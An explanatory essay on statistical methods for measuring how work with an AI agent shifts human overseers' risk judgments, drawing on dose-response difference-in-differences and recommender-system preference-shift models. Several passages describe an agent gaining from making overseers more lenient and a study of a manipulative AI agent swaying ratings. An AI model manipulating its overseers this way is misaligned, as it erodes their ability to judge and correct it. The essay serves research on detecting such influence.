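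Delays can help identify a cause. Suppose an overseer's ratings fall after a total of 60 hours with the agent. Heavy users reach that total after four weeks of use, at the end of week 16, and light users after twelve, at the end of week 24. A news story or new company guidance would usually change both groups' ratings at the same time. If overseers' errors are independent, the weekly average for a group of 15 has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the panel data would show fairly well when a sudden 4-point fall occurred in each group. A gradual decline would be much harder to date.

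### What a comparison of doses can show

Callaway and colleagues distinguish the effect of a dose compared with no treatment from the effect of a higher dose compared with a lower one. Let the dose $D$ be an overseer's weekly hours with the AI, and let $\Delta Y$ be the change in their average rating. In their notation, $ATT(d \mid d')$ is the average effect that dose $d$ would have, compared with none, on people who received dose $d'$. So $ATT(5 \mid 15)$ is the average effect that five hours a week would have had, compared with none, on overseers who used the AI for 15 hours a week.

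Estimating the effect of the dose that each group really received requires only ordinary parallel trends between that group and the unexposed overseers. The effect is then

$$ATT(d \mid d) = E[\Delta Y \mid D = d] - E[\Delta Y \mid D = 0].$$

For the light users this gives −2.5 − (−1) = −1.5 points, and for the heavy users −5.5 − (−1) = −4.5 points.

It is tempting to conclude that ten extra hours a week lower ratings by another 3 points. But the two effects belong to different people. Adding and subtracting $ATT(5 \mid 15)$ splits the difference into two parts:

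$$ATT(15 \mid 15) - ATT(5 \mid 5) = \underbrace{ATT(15 \mid 15) - ATT(5 \mid 15)}_{\text{effect of ten extra hours on heavy users}} + \underbrace{ATT(5 \mid 15) - ATT(5 \mid 5)}_{\text{selection}} .$$

The selection term is the difference between how heavy and light users would react to the same five hours. Nobody observed the heavy users at five hours, so the ratings cannot reveal its size. Each of these possibilities fits the panel equally well:

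| Effect that 5 hours would have had on heavy users | Effect of the ten extra hours | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −4 | +1 |
| −1.5 | −3 | 0 |
| −3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| −4.5 | 0 | −3 |

If five hours a week would already have shifted the heavy users by −3 points, only half of the apparent effect comes from the extra hours. The other half arises because people whom the agent reassures more easily also use it more. In the last row, cutting heavy users back to five hours a week would not change their judgments.

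#### Strong parallel trends

To interpret the whole 3-point difference as the effect of the extra hours, the analyst has to assume that light users show how heavy users would have reacted to five hours a week. This is the version for two groups of what Callaway and colleagues call *strong parallel trends*. In general, it states that for every dose $d$,

$$E[Y_{t_1}(d) - Y_{t_0}(0) \mid D > 0] = E[Y_{t_1}(d) - Y_{t_0}(0) \mid D = d].$$

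The left side is the average change if every exposed overseer had received dose $d$, and the right side is the average change among those who did. The assumption allows AI users to differ from non-users, but it requires the dose that overseers choose to be unrelated to how they would react to it. Callaway and colleagues observe that researchers often state the ordinary assumption and then interpret their results as if they had made the strong one.

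Ratings from before exposure cannot show how anyone reacts to five or fifteen hours of AI use, because nobody in the panel uses the AI until week 13. Heavy and light users could have had identical rating trends for years and still react differently to the AI.

The strong assumption is especially likely to fail when people choose their own dose. Callaway and colleagues give an example in which each person knows how the treatment affects them and picks the dose with the best result. For an overseer, this could mean using the agent until more experience with it no longer makes its plans look safer. A slightly higher dose would then have no effect on anyone, but risk judgments could still show a clear gradient across dose groups because different people stop at different points.

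*Difference-in-differences with stochastic policy shifts of a continuous treatment* (2025) studies what would happen if the whole distribution of doses shifted, for example if everyone tended to use the AI somewhat more. This question is more modest, but the method still needs an assumption about how outcomes would have changed under doses that people did not receive.

An organisation that has given the AI to every overseer has no unexposed group, so it can only compare overseers who use the AI more with those who use it less. David Card faced the same problem when he studied the rise in the American federal minimum wage in the early 1990s. The rise applied to every state, so he compared states by the share of teenagers who had been earning less than the new minimum. Comparing overseers in this way can still estimate the effect of more use under the strong assumption, but it cannot show how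 far the AI has shifted judgments compared with no AI.

### Why one regression coefficient is not enough

Analysts often summarise a dose-response relationship by fitting a single line to everyone's changes, including those of people with a dose of zero. Yu shows that the slope of this line mixes two comparisons. The *level contrast*, $\Delta_L$, is the ordinary difference-in-differences estimate for the exposed and unexposed groups. The *within-cohort slope*, $\theta$, uses only people who started at the same time and measures how much more their ratings changed for each additional hour. If $\mu$ and $V$ are the mean and variance of the dose among the exposed, and $u$ is the unexposed share of the whole sample, the usual coefficient is

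$$\beta = \lambda\,\theta + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\Delta_L}{\mu}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{V}{V + u\,\mu^2}.$$

In the example panel, the exposed overseers' doses have a mean of 10 hours and a variance of 25. Half of the panel is unexposed, so $\lambda = 25/(25 + 50) = 1/3$. The within-cohort slope and the level contrast per hour are both −3/10 = −0.3 points per hour, so their mixture is also −0.3 and the problem does not show.

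It does show if the AI's effect is saturated. Suppose light and heavy users both changed by −4 points. The within-cohort slope is then zero, but the level contrast is still −3, so the usual coefficient is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times (-0.3) = -0.2 .$$

The heavy users changed no more than the light users, but a manager could easily read the coefficient as a warning that each extra hour lowers ratings by 0.2 points. The coefficient also depends on the number of unexposed people in the sample. It would be about −0.23 with 90 unexposed overseers instead of 30, and −0.15 with 10, even if each person's judgments changed by the same amount as before.

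Yu recommends reporting the two comparisons separately because they need different assumptions. The level contrast needs ordinary parallel trends. The slope requires that, among the exposed, the change that would have happened without the AI is unrelated to the dose. Suppose that without the AI, light users would not have changed and heavy users would have fallen by 2 points. Their average change would have been −1, the same as in the unexposed group, so the level contrast of −3 is correct. But 0.2 of the 0.3 points per hour in the slope would come from the heavy users' existing trend. Even if that trend were unrelated to the dose, the slope could reflect the selection described above.

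In the fracturing data, between 88% and 98% of the weight in the usual coefficient fell on the level contrast. This was also the comparison that failed its check, because employment in the fracturing counties had already been changing differently from employment in the other counties. An analyst who reported only the coefficient would present it as an effect per point of geological score, when it mostly reflected a doubtful comparison between two groups of counties.

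The original preparation of the same data gave a dose of zero to 44 counties that had no geological score. When Yu removed these counties, the level contrast for the later years rose from 0.043 to 0.051, while the slope stayed the same. An organisation that treats missing usage logs as zero hours would likewise put AI users in its comparison group. If it did this to five additional heavy users in the example panel, the average change in the unexposed group would appear to be −1.6 instead of −1.

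#### Allowing for some selection

Analysts who cannot rule out selection can calculate how much of it would change their conclusion. Let $s$ be the largest plausible difference between two groups' reactions to the same dose, per hour of difference in their actual use. Yu shows that the causal part of the slope lies within $s$ of the measured slope, so the analyst can widen the confidence interval by $s$ on each side. Yu derives this for continuous doses, but the same arithmetic works for two groups.

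The slope in the example panel has a 95% interval from about −0.68 to 0.08 points per hour, which includes zero even before allowing for selection. With four times as many overseers at each dose and the same averages, the interval would run from −0.49 to −0.11. The conclusion that extra hours matter would then hold for selection of up to 0.11 points per hour. In the case where five hours would have shifted heavy users by −3 points, selection is 0.15 points per hour, so even this larger study would be inconclusive.

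### Chosen and assigned doses

A four-week chatbot experiment by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) illustrates the difference between a dose that people choose and a treatment that researchers assign. The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

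*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al.) found no significant effects of the assigned conditions. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, regardless of condition.

Heavy use may have harmed these people, but people who were already becoming lonelier may also have turned to the chatbot more. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because the researchers randomised the kind of conversation and not the amount. For the same reason, the lack of significant effects from the assigned conditions does not show that heavy use is harmless. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would help account for existing differences, but not for a person whose life got worse in the second week and who then chatted more.

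The organisation can assign the dose to its overseers. It could randomly assign exposed overseers to work with the agent for either 5 or 15 hours a week. The two groups would then react the same way to the same dose on average, so $ATT(5 \mid 15)$ would equal $ATT(5 \mid 5)$ apart from chance, and the difference between the groups would measure the effect of the extra hours. Detecting a 3-point difference with 80% probability would take about 50 overseers in each group, and a 1.5-point difference would take about 200 in each.

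Some overseers will not keep to their assigned hours, but the analyst should still compare the groups as assigned, because regrouping people by their actual use would reintroduce selection bias. Suppose overseers assigned 15 hours average 12, those assigned 5 average 6, and the first group's ratings fall by 1.2 points more. If the assignment affects judgments only through the hours worked, the effect is −1.2/6 = −0.2 points per hour. This figure applies to overseers whose hours change with their assignment, and perhaps not to those who ignore it.

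If managers refuse to assign AI use at random, they may still have records of accidental differences in use. For example, a server failure that keeps one team off the agent for a month reduces that team's use for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinion of AI. Such events are rarely long or common enough to replace a planned experiment.

### When leniency leads to more use

An overseer who has become more relaxed about risk, for whatever reason, may volunteer for more work with the agent. This is *reverse causation*, because leniency increases AI use. It could produce the panel's gradient even if AI use had no effect on judgment.

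The order of events offers a partial check on whether AI use drives leniency or leniency drives use. A rise in hours should come before a fall in ratings in the first case and after it in the second. In the example panel, the analyst could first compare future heavy and light users over the twelve weeks before anyone had the AI. If the future heavy users' ratings were already falling faster, the AI's effects on them cannot explain that difference. The check is weak with 15 people in each group, because ratings noise alone gives the difference between the groups' changes across two baseline rounds a standard error of about 1.3 points. Even with 500 units, a test of earlier trends in Yu's simulations detected the weaker of two dose-related trends only 31% of the time.

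After week 13, the analyst can test whether a change in hours in one round predicts a change in ratings in the next, and whether a change in ratings predicts a later change in hours. This comparison is biased towards concluding that AI use changes ratings rather than the reverse, because usage logs record hours almost exactly, while the measured change in one overseer's average rating between two rounds has an error of about 3.5 points. If true changes between rounds have a standard deviation of 2 points, this error shrinks the estimated influence of ratings on hours to about a quarter of its real size, so a strong influence could look negligible.

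The order of events can also mislead when both changes have a common cause. An overseer who becomes enthusiastic about AI after a conference might sign up for more hours the next day, while their risk ratings fall slowly over the following two months. Their AI use would rise first without having caused the leniency.

It is safer to define the dose as the hours the organisation assigned in week 13 and to ignore later changes that overseers chose themselves. This also fits Yu's method, which assumes that each dose stays fixed from the start. But if leniency and use reinforce each other, a fixed dose gives only the total effect of the assignment, including everything that followed from it. Separating the steps of this loop requires an explicit model of how people change. Some recommender-system researchers learn such models from data.

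## Estimating AI-induced change with methods from recommender-system research

A recommender system chooses which videos, songs or articles people see next, and what they see can change what they want. Companies usually judge such a system by *engagement*, such as how often users click. Some tastes are easier to serve than others, because more content exists for them or because people with those tastes click more predictably. A system trained to maximise engagement over a long period can therefore increase it by moving users towards those tastes, even if no engineer intended this.

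*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who dislikes them. The first one gives the system a reward of −100 but turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one gives +100. The system's total reward is positive from the third one onwards. A system that considers only the next click would not show Bob conspiracy theories, but it would show clickbait, because the resulting loss of trust comes later.

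An AI agent trained to win approvals would have a similar incentive, since a more lenient overseer approves more of its later requests. An agent trained for something else could still shift the overseer's judgment by accident. In both cases, estimating the shift requires knowing how the overseer would have rated risks without the AI. Ratings from an unexposed group can provide an estimate. Some recommender-system researchers instead use a model of how people change to predict what would have happened without exposure.

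They can take that model from existing theory or learn it from data, as *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) explains. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) uses theory. After a person sees item $v_t$, their preferences $u_t$ change according to

$$u_{t+1} = u_t + \gamma f(u_t, v_t) + \text{noise},$$

where $f$ stands for a psychological effect, such as coming to like what one sees often, and $\gamma$ is its strength. Psychology offers no agreed $f$ for how a risk judgment responds to months of work with an AI agent, which makes the learned approach attractive for overseers.

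### Learning how preferences change

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest proposal of this kind. It represents a user's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers, $u_t$, and each item as another list, $x$. The item's value to the user is the dot product $u_t^T x$. In the paper's experiments, both lists represent directions on a circle, so the value is 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they are opposite.

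Nobody can observe $u_t$, so the method needs a *choice rule* that links preferences to clicks:

$$P(x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto P(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta x^T u_t}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the *slate*, the selection of items on offer, and $P(s_t = x)$ is the share of the slate that item $x$ takes up. The number $\beta$ sets how consistently people choose what they value. If a slate contains equal amounts of an item worth 1 and an item worth 0, a user picks the better one 73% of the time when $\beta = 1$ and 98% of the time when $\beta = 4$.

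A neural network then learns from records of past slates and clicks. It reads a user's history and produces a probability for each possible preference. The choice rule converts these probabilities into a predicted click:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid \text{history}, s_{t+1}) = \sum_{u} P(x_{t+1} \mid u, s_{t+1})\, P(u \mid \text{history}).$$

Training adjusts the network until the predicted clicks resemble the real ones. The training data don't include the true preferences, but the network can predict clicks well only if its estimates of these hidden preferences are useful.

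To anticipate the effect of a new recommender, the researchers simulate it:

1. The network estimates the user's preferences from the history so far.
2. The new recommender selects a slate.
3. The program draws a simulated click from the network's prediction.
4. It adds the slate and the click to the history and returns to the first step.

Averaging many simulated histories gives the expected preference trajectory. In a retrospective variant, one network estimates a user's initial preferences from their later clicks, and another predicts how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender from the start. Organisations that monitor overseers usually need this variant, because they want to know how judgments would have changed without the AI they already use.

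### The distance from a safe trajectory

A predicted change still needs something to compare it with. Carroll and colleagues define some trajectories as *safe shifts*, meaning changes that they trust not to be especially harmful, and measure how far a recommender $\pi$ takes people away from them:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[ (u_t^{\pi})^T x_t - (u_t^{\text{safe}})^T x_t \right].$$

The formula computes two values for each item $x_t$ that users choose under the recommender, one from their current preferences and one from the preferences they would have had on the safe trajectory. Suppose a recommender has moved someone from a preference at 130° to one at 270°, and the person picks an item at 270°. The item is worth 1 under the new preference and $\cos 140° \approx -0.77$ under the old one, so this choice adds 1.77 to the distance.

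The researchers use two safe trajectories. The first keeps the user's *initial preferences*, $u_0$, forever, which the researchers call a very crude proposal. The second follows *natural preference shifts*, the changes that would occur without the recommender's influence. Ideally, these would be the changes of a person who could see and weigh all available content. No such person exists, so the researchers approximate these shifts with the changes under random recommendations.

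Although they call $D$ a distance, it can be negative, since the chosen items may suit the safe preferences better than they suit the current preferences. Gains on some items can also cancel losses on others, so a value near zero doesn't guarantee that preferences have stayed the same.

### A test on simulated users

All the users in the test were simulated, because checking the estimates requires knowing people's true preferences. They started with preferences around 130°. They expected future slates to resemble the current one and tended to adopt preferences that would make them enjoy what they expected to see. Their choices were most consistent when their preferences were around 270°, where $\beta$ was 4. There was a smaller peak in consistency around 80°, where $\beta$ was 1. A recommender could therefore increase engagement by moving everyone's preferences to 270°.

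The reinforcement-learning recommender, which maximised long-term engagement, did so. Under random recommendations, preferences mostly drifted the other way, towards 80°. The table gives totals averaged over 1,000 trajectories, calculated with the true rules of user behaviour. The reported sums differ slightly from the sums of the rounded columns.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences (engagement) | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
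|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The reinforcement-learning recommender got more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its users chose items that they would, on balance, have disliked under their initial or natural preferences. Subtracting the columns gives the reinforcement-learning recommender's distance from the natural trajectory, 7.49 − (−1.09) ≈ 8.6, compared with 3.7 for the short-sighted one.

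The penalised versions lose reward for moving users away from the safe trajectories. If the two distances have weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, the training target is

$$(1 - \nu_1 - \nu_2)\,(\text{current}) + \nu_1\,(\text{initial}) + \nu_2\,(\text{natural}),$$

where each word in brackets stands for the corresponding column. Carroll and colleagues gave the three columns equal weight, so it is no surprise that the penalised systems did best on the sum. The price is more informative. For the reinforcement-learning recommender, the penalty cut engagement by about 30%, which the researchers call slight. Its distance from the initial preferences was also 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93, an example of the negative values that the formula allows.

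#### Results with a learned model

An organisation would not know the true rules of human behaviour, so the researchers repeated the test with a network that had to learn them. They generated 10,000 simulated trajectories of ten choices each, trained the network on 7,500 and checked it on the rest. It estimated users' next preferences almost as well as an exact calculation using the true rules. A penalised recommender trained only on users simulated by the network scored 15.52 when tested on users simulated with the true rules, not far below 16.05.

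The network was much worse at measuring the size of a shift. For the unpenalised reinforcement-learning recommender, it estimated the value by natural preferences at 2.05 when the true figure was −1.09, and engagement at 5.58 when the true figure was 7.49. Its estimate of the distance from the natural trajectory was therefore about 3.5, less than half the true 8.6. The network still ranked each penalised recommender above its unpenalised counterpart, so an organisation could perhaps use such a model to choose between two agents, but not to report how many points of leniency an agent had caused.

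This happened under favourable conditions. In half of the training data, the recommender showed the same slate as the random baseline 80% of the time, so the network trained on many examples close to the trajectory it later had to predict. Even so, the backward-looking variant did somewhat worse than the others.

The researchers also gave the network a wrong choice rule. Its preference estimates stayed close to the exact calculation when the error was moderate but were less accurate when it was larger. A wrong rule also predicted clicks less well, which an organisation could notice without seeing a true preference. But the researchers only changed $\beta$, which sets how random choices are in different parts of the circle. They did not test a rule with the wrong form, such as one that ignores habit or time pressure.

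### Evidence from real people

Real people's preferences can change quickly without anyone trying to change them. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), 78 people rated the same 50 comics for enjoyment on a nine-point scale, in sessions of less than half an hour. Forty saw the five comic series in rotation, while the others saw all ten comics from one series before the next. The people who saw them in rotation rated a liberal political series 0.57 points higher on average. Two other series showed smaller significant differences.

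Tiredness may explain part of this, because the second order placed each whole series at one stage of the session. The average also combined opposite reactions, since people who read comics less than daily rated the liberal series about 1.5 points higher in the rotating order, while daily readers rated it about 0.7 points lower. This split is tentative because each subgroup had only 16 to 23 people.

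*Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022) comes closer to the design that a study of overseers would need. Researchers observed listeners for four weeks, then randomly assigned them to more or less diverse recommendations and repeated a questionnaire until the twelfth week. Companies run much larger comparisons. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) describes one at the furniture retailer Wayfair, where 95% of customers saw its recommender and 5% saw popular products instead. The comparison tracked searches, clicks and purchases, which are only indirect evidence of what people wanted.

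Observational data cover longer periods but do not show what caused the change. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) analysed Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 with a measure of how hard it is for users to change their preferences. Among users who did change, this measure rose significantly over that period, but the study had no comparison group without recommendations. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) also tracks changing tastes in real book data without attributing them to the recommender. None of these studies predicted how people's preferences would have developed under a different recommender and then checked the prediction.

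Ratings can partly reveal hidden preferences. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants rated several options before and after talking with an AI agent. The groups started with similar ratings, but after talking with a manipulative agent, people rated the best option lower and a harmful one higher. The ratings showed this change, so the researchers didn't have to infer it from clicks.

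### Applying the method to overseers

Each part of the recommender model has a counterpart in oversight:

| Recommender system | Oversight |
|---|---|
| Slates of items | The AI's messages and proposed actions |
| Clicks | Approvals and vignette ratings |
| Hidden preferences | The weights an overseer gives to different kinds of harm |
| Choice rule | How those weights lead to a rating or an approval |
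| Natural shifts | How the weights would have changed without the AI |

Approvals, like clicks, reveal preferences only about the things on offer. If an agent stops proposing changes to the network, its overseers' approvals contain no information about how they now judge such changes. Repeated vignettes keep asking, and an analyst can estimate the weights from the ratings with a simple equation:

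$$\text{rating} = a_t + w_{t1}\,(\text{severity}) + w_{t2}\,(\text{irreversibility}) + \dots + \text{error}.$$

The ratings still depend on how overseers use the scale, which is the problem that rater models address.

Suppose half of the example panel's vignettes describe actions that nobody could reverse, and the exposed overseers' averages are as follows:

| | Weeks 9–12 | Weeks 33–36, predicted without the AI | Weeks 33–36, observed | Observed minus predicted |
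|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible actions | 40 | 39 | 38 | −1 |
| Irreversible actions | 56 | 55 | 50 | −5 |
| All actions | 48 | 47 | 44 | −3 |

The prediction comes from the simplest possible model, in which everyone's ratings would have fallen by 1 point, as the unexposed overseers' ratings did, so the overall estimate is −3, the same as in difference-in-differences. The hidden weights also show that the fall is concentrated in irreversible actions. Irreversibility used to raise a rating by 16 points and now raises it by 12. Noise in both groups' ratings gives this 4-point change a standard error of about 1.8, so it is suggestive but not certain.

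A different model of change gives a different estimate of the induced shift. The unexposed overseers fell from 52 to 51, perhaps because people without the AI gradually approach a level of 46 and this group covered a sixth of the distance. The exposed overseers, who started at 48, would then have fallen by only a third of a point without the AI, to 47.7, and the induced shift would be −3.7. Both models fit the unexposed group's averages perfectly. Individual ratings might help an analyst choose between them, but regression to the mean also makes high raters seem to approach a common level, so the analyst could easily mistake noise for a real tendency.

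Predictions also get worse with time for reasons unrelated to AI. When Keswani and colleagues trained models on people's choices between kidney patients, the models' errors grew over later sessions for participants with unstable judgments, although none of them had worked with an AI. A gap between observed and predicted ratings is therefore not enough to show that AI changed the ratings. The analyst should leave some unexposed overseers out of the training data and predict their later ratings to measure how large the gap is without AI exposure.

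An analyst can adapt the distance formula too. Suppose an overseer approves ten of the agent's requests and rates their risk at 26 on average, while the model predicts that the same person would have rated them at 31 without the AI. The distance is 5 points per request. This version gives most weight to changes that affect real approvals. But the analyst should report the distance separately for each kind of action, so that growing leniency about deletions does not cancel out growing strictness about network changes.

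### What breaks with a real panel

The simulated network learned from 75,000 choices in 7,500 trajectories. The example panel has 8,640 ratings made without the AI, including those from the exposed overseers' first twelve weeks, but they come from only 60 people. A rating carries more information than a click, but 60 people are too few to show the many ways judgments might develop. A large network would mostly memorise their ratings. A model with a few parameters shared by all overseers is more realistic.

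Past AI behaviour may also be too uniform. If everyone has worked with the same agent, the data cannot show how overseers would respond to one that explained itself less. Having several versions would help little if each replaced the last for everyone at once, because their effects would be hard to separate from other changes over time. An organisation could instead vary the agent's behaviour at random, for example by having it give long explanations for some requests and short ones for others.

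The choice rule is uncertain because overseers approve requests for many reasons. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers told participants different things about how a music system would learn from them, although the songs in the listening sessions were random for everyone. Participants changed their behaviour to influence what they would get later. An overseer who knows that the agent learns from refusals might likewise refuse a harmless request to make the agent more careful, and the model would wrongly infer that the overseer judged the request very risky. Carroll and colleagues note that even with the right rule, different preferences can produce identical choices.

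The random baseline is a particularly poor fit because random recommendations also influence people. Suppose each item a person sees moves their preferences a tenth of the way towards it. Random items point in all directions and cancel out on average, so after ten of them only about 35% of the original preference remains ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). The person has become nearly indifferent, which is unlikely to happen naturally. For overseers, the equivalent would be an agent that proposed actions at random and so filled the queue with dangerous requests. A change in the mix of cases can by itself change people's standards.

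Ordinary work without the AI is a better baseline, but the organisation has to define what that means before it calculates anything. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference from how a person would have changed if the system had always done nothing, and they acknowledge that "doing nothing" is hard to specify in practice. Without the agent, human staff might have made the same requests, or nobody might have, and the organisation has to choose which of these alternatives to use.

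The baseline also includes any effect of the vignettes on overseers' judgments. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research in which asking people about their preferences helped to form those preferences. A model trained on monitored overseers therefore predicts how monitored people change, even when they do not use the AI.

### Telling learning from unwanted influence

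A correct estimate of the induced shift would still not show whether the shift was bad. For example, the overseer's rating for deleting log files fell from 60 to 35 after they learned that the agent always checks for a backup. All 25 points count as a departure from the overseer's initial views, and probably from natural shifts too. The 2022 paper accepts such false alarms and treats a departure from the safe trajectories as a reason to investigate.

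The baselines are riskier when used as targets for training an AI. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, a system that served his initial preferences would keep him one, and would pull him back if he changed his mind. The 2024 paper calls this *lock-in*. Similarly, an organisation that recorded its baseline just after a serious accident could hold overseers to a level of alarm that later evidence didn't support.

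Accepting whatever people believe now has the opposite fault. If an agent talked an overseer into ignoring missing backups, that overseer would then rate the agent well. This is a practical concern because, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out, personalised assistants target the user's current inferred preferences.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets, including these, and conclude that each either permits undesirable influence or is impractically cautious. The most cautious accepts a system's behaviour $\pi$ only if the person would prefer it to inaction in every state of mind $\theta$ that they could reach:

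$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta,$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected value by the standards of that state. A safety board could borrow the idea by raising a risk limit only if its members' ratings from before exposure, their current ratings and those of unexposed colleagues would all allow it. This would protect the board against persuasion. It would also block a justified change until the unexposed colleagues had learned the same facts.

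The mathematics does not determine which changes are legitimate. As the 2024 paper points out, the same equations can describe Bob's descent into conspiracy theories or a change that most people would welcome. The paper also combines beliefs, preferences and emotions in its states of mind, but for overseers it helps to separate them. The chance that a deletion will harm a patient is a matter of fact that overseers can estimate better with experience of the agent, while how much harm to accept in exchange for faster work is a matter of values. Kanwal and Tran want AI influence to leave people's values "reflectively endorsed" and "epistemically grounded", among other conditions. An organisation can test the second of these more easily than the first.

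One possible test is to record what the exposed overseers say they have learned, have independent specialists check it, and give the checked record to a random half of the unexposed overseers after the main comparison. If their ratings fall by 2 points more than those of the other half, information that anyone can check would account for about 2 of the 3 points of induced shift. The remaining point could reflect experience that is hard to put into writing, or influence without evidence. The test would need far more people than the example panel has.

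Comparing rating changes across vignettes can help show, with less effort, whether what overseers learned about the agent explains the change. Learning that the agent checks for backups is a reason to rate its deletions as less risky, but not its changes to a firewall. If both ratings fall equally, the overseers may have learned something broader about how careful the agent is, and they should be able to say what. If they cannot, or if their estimates of harm are unchanged but they now allow actions they used to refuse, the facts about backups do not explain the change.
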